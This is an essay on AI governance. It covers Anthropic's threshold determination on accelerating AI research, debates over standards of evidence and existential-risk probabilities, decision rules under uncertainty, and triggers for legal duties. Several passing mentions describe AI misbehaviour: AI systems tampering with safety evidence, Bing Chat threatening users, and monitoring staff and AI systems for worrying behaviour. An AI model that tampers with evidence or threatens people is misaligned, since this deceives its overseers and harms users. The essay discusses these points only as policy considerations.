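Using forecasts instead of the measured pace can change the answer considerably. Suppose Anthropic forecasts a pace of 2.4 times the baseline for its next few models, with uncertainty 50% larger than in the index. The chance of exceeding twice the baseline would then be about 73%, compared with 40% for the pace already measured. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. METR says it could not share forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the evidence behind the decision.

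Anthropic had a good reason to include expectations in the rule. It acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score measures the results of past research, and it takes several scores to establish a trend. Suppose the index normally gains 10 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles to 20. The company finishes a model every two months, and scores typically scatter by 2 points around the trend.

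| Time since the pace doubled | Models tested | 95% interval for the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 0.95 to 3.05 times the old pace |
| 12 months | 7 | 1.6 to 2.4 times the old pace |

After six months, the company wouldn't be sure that the pace had changed. After a year, it would know that progress was faster but not whether the pace had doubled, and by then it would have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Including unreleased models helps because it adds recent points to the trend. Mowshowitz notes that doing so raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

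METR dates the faster trend from October 2025, about thirteen months before Anthropic made its determination. Anthropic wasn't necessarily thirteen months late, because part of the early acceleration had other causes. But a rule that required a proven doubling would have delayed the decision further, while progress continued at nearly twice the old rate. Relying on forecasts seems right for a threshold like this one, provided the company publishes the forecast's probability and someone outside the company can later score it.

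### What the determination required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy lists what the company plans to do by itself:

- Complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers.
- Keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems.
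- Test its models systematically for harmful tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined.
- Publish risk reports on this work and have at least one independent expert body review them.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6, almost three months early, the company reached its goal for testing its safeguards, using an automated system that it compared with its reward programmes for biological-weapons filters.

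The policy recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting these recommendations on its own.

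Anthropic commits to delaying development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that the risk is contained before it continues. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match them. Neither applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. A finding that Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore may not change its release schedule, even though the danger may be greatest when several companies are racing.

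In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the next model would come six weeks late, more than 100 employees would move to safety work, and Amodei had asked Congress for rules on AI.

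The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks best. Pausing general release gives the company more time to prepare safeguards for customers, but it doesn't by itself slow research inside the company, where the acceleration is happening.

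## Precaution and standards of evidence in public policy

Amodei was asking Congress to legislate about dangers that nobody can yet measure well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, which does not recommend any policy.

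More research funding would help researchers gather evidence only somewhat faster. The best models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to pass. Companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and some harms appear only once people use a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

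A government, like a company, can act now or wait for a better test, but the choice is harder for a government. Repealing a law can take years, whereas a company can switch off an unnecessary filter in a day. A government also has to justify its rules to people who reject the forecast behind them. Much of the debate is therefore about how much evidence a law needs.

### How much evidence to ask for

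In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policies that commit a government heavily should address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. The novice biology trial measured marginal risk, since both groups had internet access but only one had AI.

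In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high standard of evidence favours action on risks that are easy to study. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause.

A new kind of danger may leave no record before the first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Those successes had reassured its engineers but were weak evidence of safety. Even if each launch had carried a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would have gone well about 5% of the time.

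Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

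The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the danger was real in both cases. A fair test would also count warnings that proved wrong, since a government with a low standard of evidence would have acted on those too. By 1965 researchers also had data on large numbers of smokers who had died, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The history shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not whether a particular demand is one. Casper and colleagues add that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to industry. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

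Their distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must record, as nutrition labelling requirements do. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

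They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Without a legal duty, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. One legal guide they quote warns firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later sway a jury. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States only one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

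Supporters of evidence-based policy can endorse most of this list. Governments can get evidence sooner by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to publish the results, and monitoring harm afterwards. They can also protect outside researchers from legal action for breaking a model's safeguards to study them. These measures are cheap for companies that already do much of this voluntarily.

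But evidence may come too late even if a government pays for it. If a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year, it has a 36% chance of arriving before a two-year study ends. Reports also don't stop a dangerous release unless someone has the power to act on them. And as Transformer points out, the clearest evidence of a catastrophic risk would be the catastrophe itself.

### Whether a probability can justify a law

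When direct evidence is missing, people often offer a probability of catastrophe instead. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments shouldn't use these numbers. One example it gives is the set of estimates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

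| Group | Lower quarter below | Median | Upper quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

These people had spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic, and they think all three fail here. There are no similar past events to count. There is also no reliable theory, whereas astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small impacts to estimate the danger from large asteroids. Forecasters can't rely on their track records either, because skill at predicting elections or benchmark scores may not carry over to extinction.

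An example with two forecasters shows how hard it can be to detect errors in very low probabilities. Both know the true probability of every event, but one reports it honestly and the other never reports less than 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better using the logarithmic score, and around a trillion using the Brier score.

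Those figures overstate the difficulty, because grouping forecasts by their stated probability would reveal the error much faster. If forecasters gave about 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happened, that would be strong evidence that 1% was too high, since a true rate of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. But there is no such set of comparable events for AI catastrophe, so the conclusion still holds.

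Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of open models imposes losses on the people who would have used them, and it owes them a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor still think forecasts of milestones can be scored and can help with less drastic decisions, such as preparing for economic disruption.

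Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers that their principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also thinks forecasters can estimate extinction risk by breaking it into parts that have precedents: the arrival of AI more capable than people, its failure to share human goals, and the extinction of a species displaced by a more capable one.

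Multiplying the parts gives an imprecise estimate. With probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, the risk is 0.6%. If each part could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the risk could be from 0.02% to 16%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2022 tournament, most AI experts put the risk of extinction below 10%, so the claim depends on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

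The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came from one of their readers, who pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast without past cases, a tested theory or a track record. A government that leaves things as they are also relies on an estimate. If it refuses a measure that costs 2 units and would prevent 50 units of harm, it is acting as though the harm had a probability below 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.01% risk, but the government still has to choose, so it needs a rule that doesn't depend on the difference.

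### Rules for choosing without a trusted probability

The following invented example gives the losses from three policies in three situations. In the third situation, a foreign developer builds a dangerous model first, and strict limits at home have left the country's defenders with weaker tools.

| Policy | No danger | Danger at home | Danger from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 100 | 60 |
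| Testing and reporting | 2 | 50 | 40 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 30 | 110 |

Tokson recommends maximin, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. A government that considers only the first two situations would choose strict limits, because their worst case is 30, compared with 50 for testing and 100 for no new rules. He considers maximin widely accepted when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can work out the odds.

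Adding the danger from abroad reverses the result. The worst-case loss under strict limits becomes 110, which makes them the worst choice under maximin and testing the best. A government using maximin would reject strict limits however small the chance of danger from abroad, even if it were one in a million. But if the danger at home has a probability of 60%, strict limits have the lowest expected loss as long as the probability of danger from abroad stays below about 9%.

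Maximin fails when both acting and not acting can end in catastrophe. The losses in the table are averages, and any of the policies could end much worse than its average. Testers can miss a danger, and strict limits can shift development to less careful groups. If the worst case for every policy is a loss of 1,000, maximin cannot rank them. If strict limits add 1 unit of loss before the same catastrophe, their worst case is 1,001, and a government using maximin should prefer no rules, even if the limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 1%.

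This describes the dispute over AI well, since one side fears extinction from unrestricted development and the other thinks restrictions would make extinction more likely. Tokson's condition that the risk be nontrivial helps because it lets a government ignore far-fetched disasters, but calling a risk nontrivial requires a rough judgement of its probability.

A government could instead use a range of probabilities, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. If it leaves out the danger from abroad, testing has a lower expected loss than no new rules when the probability of danger at home is above about 4%, and a lower expected loss than strict limits when that probability is below about 47%. Officials who agree only that the probability is between 5% and 40% can therefore all support testing.

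Our company's five forecasters gave estimates from 1% to 60%, and each of the three policies is best somewhere in that range, so this wide range doesn't determine which one to choose. One cautious way to decide is to compare each policy's highest expected loss within the range.

| Policy | Range of 1% to 60% | Range of 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 60 | 20 |
| Testing and reporting | 31 | 12 |
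| Strict limits | 26 | 22 |

The government chooses strict limits if it includes all five forecasters, but chooses testing if it leaves out the one who said 60%. This decision rule is a milder form of maximin, and it gives great influence to whoever decides which forecasters to include.

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". Testing produces a net loss of 2 units when there is no danger, so it would meet this demanding standard only if it also brought some other benefit worth more than 2 units, such as safer ordinary software. The reader who raised the problem of uncertainty asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high, a requirement that having no new rules would fail badly.

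Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for plausible and serious scenarios, and they look for measures that do reasonably well in all of them. If the largest tolerable loss is 50, testing is the only policy in the first table that passes. If it is 40, none passes, so the planners need another policy, such as testing combined with a legal power to halt a dangerous model. Its losses could plausibly be 3 units with no danger, 35 with a danger at home and 40 with one from abroad, provided officials use the power rarely and well.

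The new policy passes in all three scenarios. It also has a lower expected loss than strict limits unless the probability of danger at home is above 77%, so even the forecaster who said 60% should prefer it. Finding a better policy did more to settle this disagreement than choosing a better decision rule, and the main advantage of planning with scenarios is that it helps people find such policies. Its weakness is that deciding which scenarios are plausible also requires a judgement of probability.

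Sarma and colleagues would let governments wait for visible effects on jobs before adopting policies in response, but would have them prepare earlier, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up. A government that expects to rely on these programmes has to build them before it knows whether it will need them.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

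Someone who multiplies probabilities by losses can't leave out a disaster just because it is far-fetched. Suppose a measure costs 10 units and would prevent a disaster that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If the disaster would cause a loss of a billion units, the expected loss is 1 and the measure isn't worth it. If someone argues that the loss is a trillion units, because it includes everyone who might ever be born, the expected loss becomes 1,000 and the measure looks worthwhile, even though the evidence that the disaster could happen hasn't changed.

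Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any finite sacrifice to avoid it.

A common remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but small risks add up. If regulators ignored any risk below 1 in 10,000, they could approve 1,000 models that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5%. Any such limit should therefore apply to the total risk a policy allows.

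It also helps to ask how much a measure would change the probability, and in which direction. A restriction on AI might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and the same chance of delaying a discovery that would have prevented extinction from another cause. Without evidence that one chance is larger, the government should disregard both and base its decision on the effects it knows something about.

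The usual estimates of AI risk are far above the range where this objection applies. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 1 in 260. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, not counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor object instead that this estimate could be much too high and nobody would be able to tell.

A government can allow for error in a forecast by checking whether its decision would still be justified under a much lower estimate. Dividing the superforecasters' figure by 100 leaves an expected loss of about 300,000 lives. A reporting law that removed 1% of that risk would save an expected 3,000 lives, which could easily justify the administrative work it requires. Halting all AI development would have far greater downsides, including the loss of any lives that better medicine might have saved, so it needs a much better-supported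 probability estimate.

### What triggers a legal duty

Lawmakers also have to decide which evidence will bring a rule into force. The main triggers in use or under discussion in December 2026 are computing power, company size, test results and incidents.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, so the threshold gives early notice and leaves little room for argument. For example, 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

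But computing power is a poor measure of danger. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations by using about 10²⁴, well below the limit. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

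Casper and colleagues defend these limits for process rules because the main downside of including a harmless model is some unnecessary paperwork. They also think governments may have no workable alternative until they can test models well themselves. That defence is reasonable for a duty to register a model, but much weaker for a ban on releasing one.

Company size is even easier to measure. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reported. This threshold would spare small companies, but it would miss a new company with a dangerous model and few customers. The revenue figure can also be up to a year old, and AI companies' revenue can grow several times over in that time.

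Test results are closer to what lawmakers care about, but getting them requires enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a duty to pass an evaluation before release can be enforced only to the extent that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can keep up. The paper counts roughly five leading developers. If each released a model every two months and a team needed six weeks per model, CAISI would need about four teams working all year. With two teams, it would have to delay about half of the models or let them through untested.

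Incidents are the most convincing evidence, but they give the least warning. California's law, as passed, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Counting near misses as incidents can prompt action earlier. If near misses are 100 times as common as disasters, there is a 99% chance that a near miss comes first. That helps only if companies recognise and report them, and some disasters may happen without a near miss beforehand.

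| Trigger | Evidence it needs | When the evidence is available |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The size of the planned training run | Before training |
| Company size | Last year's revenue | Up to a year late |
| Test results | Enough skilled testers with access to the model | During training or shortly before release |
| Incidents | Harm or a near miss that someone can trace to a model | After the event |

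All of these triggers also depend on how soon a law takes effect. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues, gave August 2, 2026, almost two and a half years later, as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

Congress has been even slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in early December.

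- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to verify models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

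Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. A law passed in June 2027 would therefore not apply in full until December 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow about 18-fold over those 18 months. Starting the emergency power first is sensible, though officials would initially have to use it without the testing system meant to show when it is needed.

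The White House can move faster, but a later administration can drop its demands just as quickly. Hashim and colleagues report that one White House body, the SI Force, gave leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Legislators could save time by passing a law before any danger appears, with stricter duties that take effect when a trigger is met. Transformer recommends setting up the framework early, because a law that came 24 months after a model crossed a dangerous threshold might be too late. But it argues that nobody yet knows enough to write particular thresholds into law. It recommends that the law require companies to make and keep if-then commitments, with government guidance on what they should contain.

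Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. They note that AI had already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. People disputed what each milestone meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen. Sarma and colleagues would use milestones to prompt a fresh assessment instead of a fixed response.

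Events since their report provide some evidence against their view. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in the American debate after Anthropic announced the cyber abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months. But eight months later, Congress had not passed any of the three main bills.

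An automatic trigger suits measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or notifying a regulator. For a ban or a long halt, the trigger could start a review with a fixed deadline. The law could require temporary safeguards until the review ends, so a disputed test result would delay the release without delaying protection.
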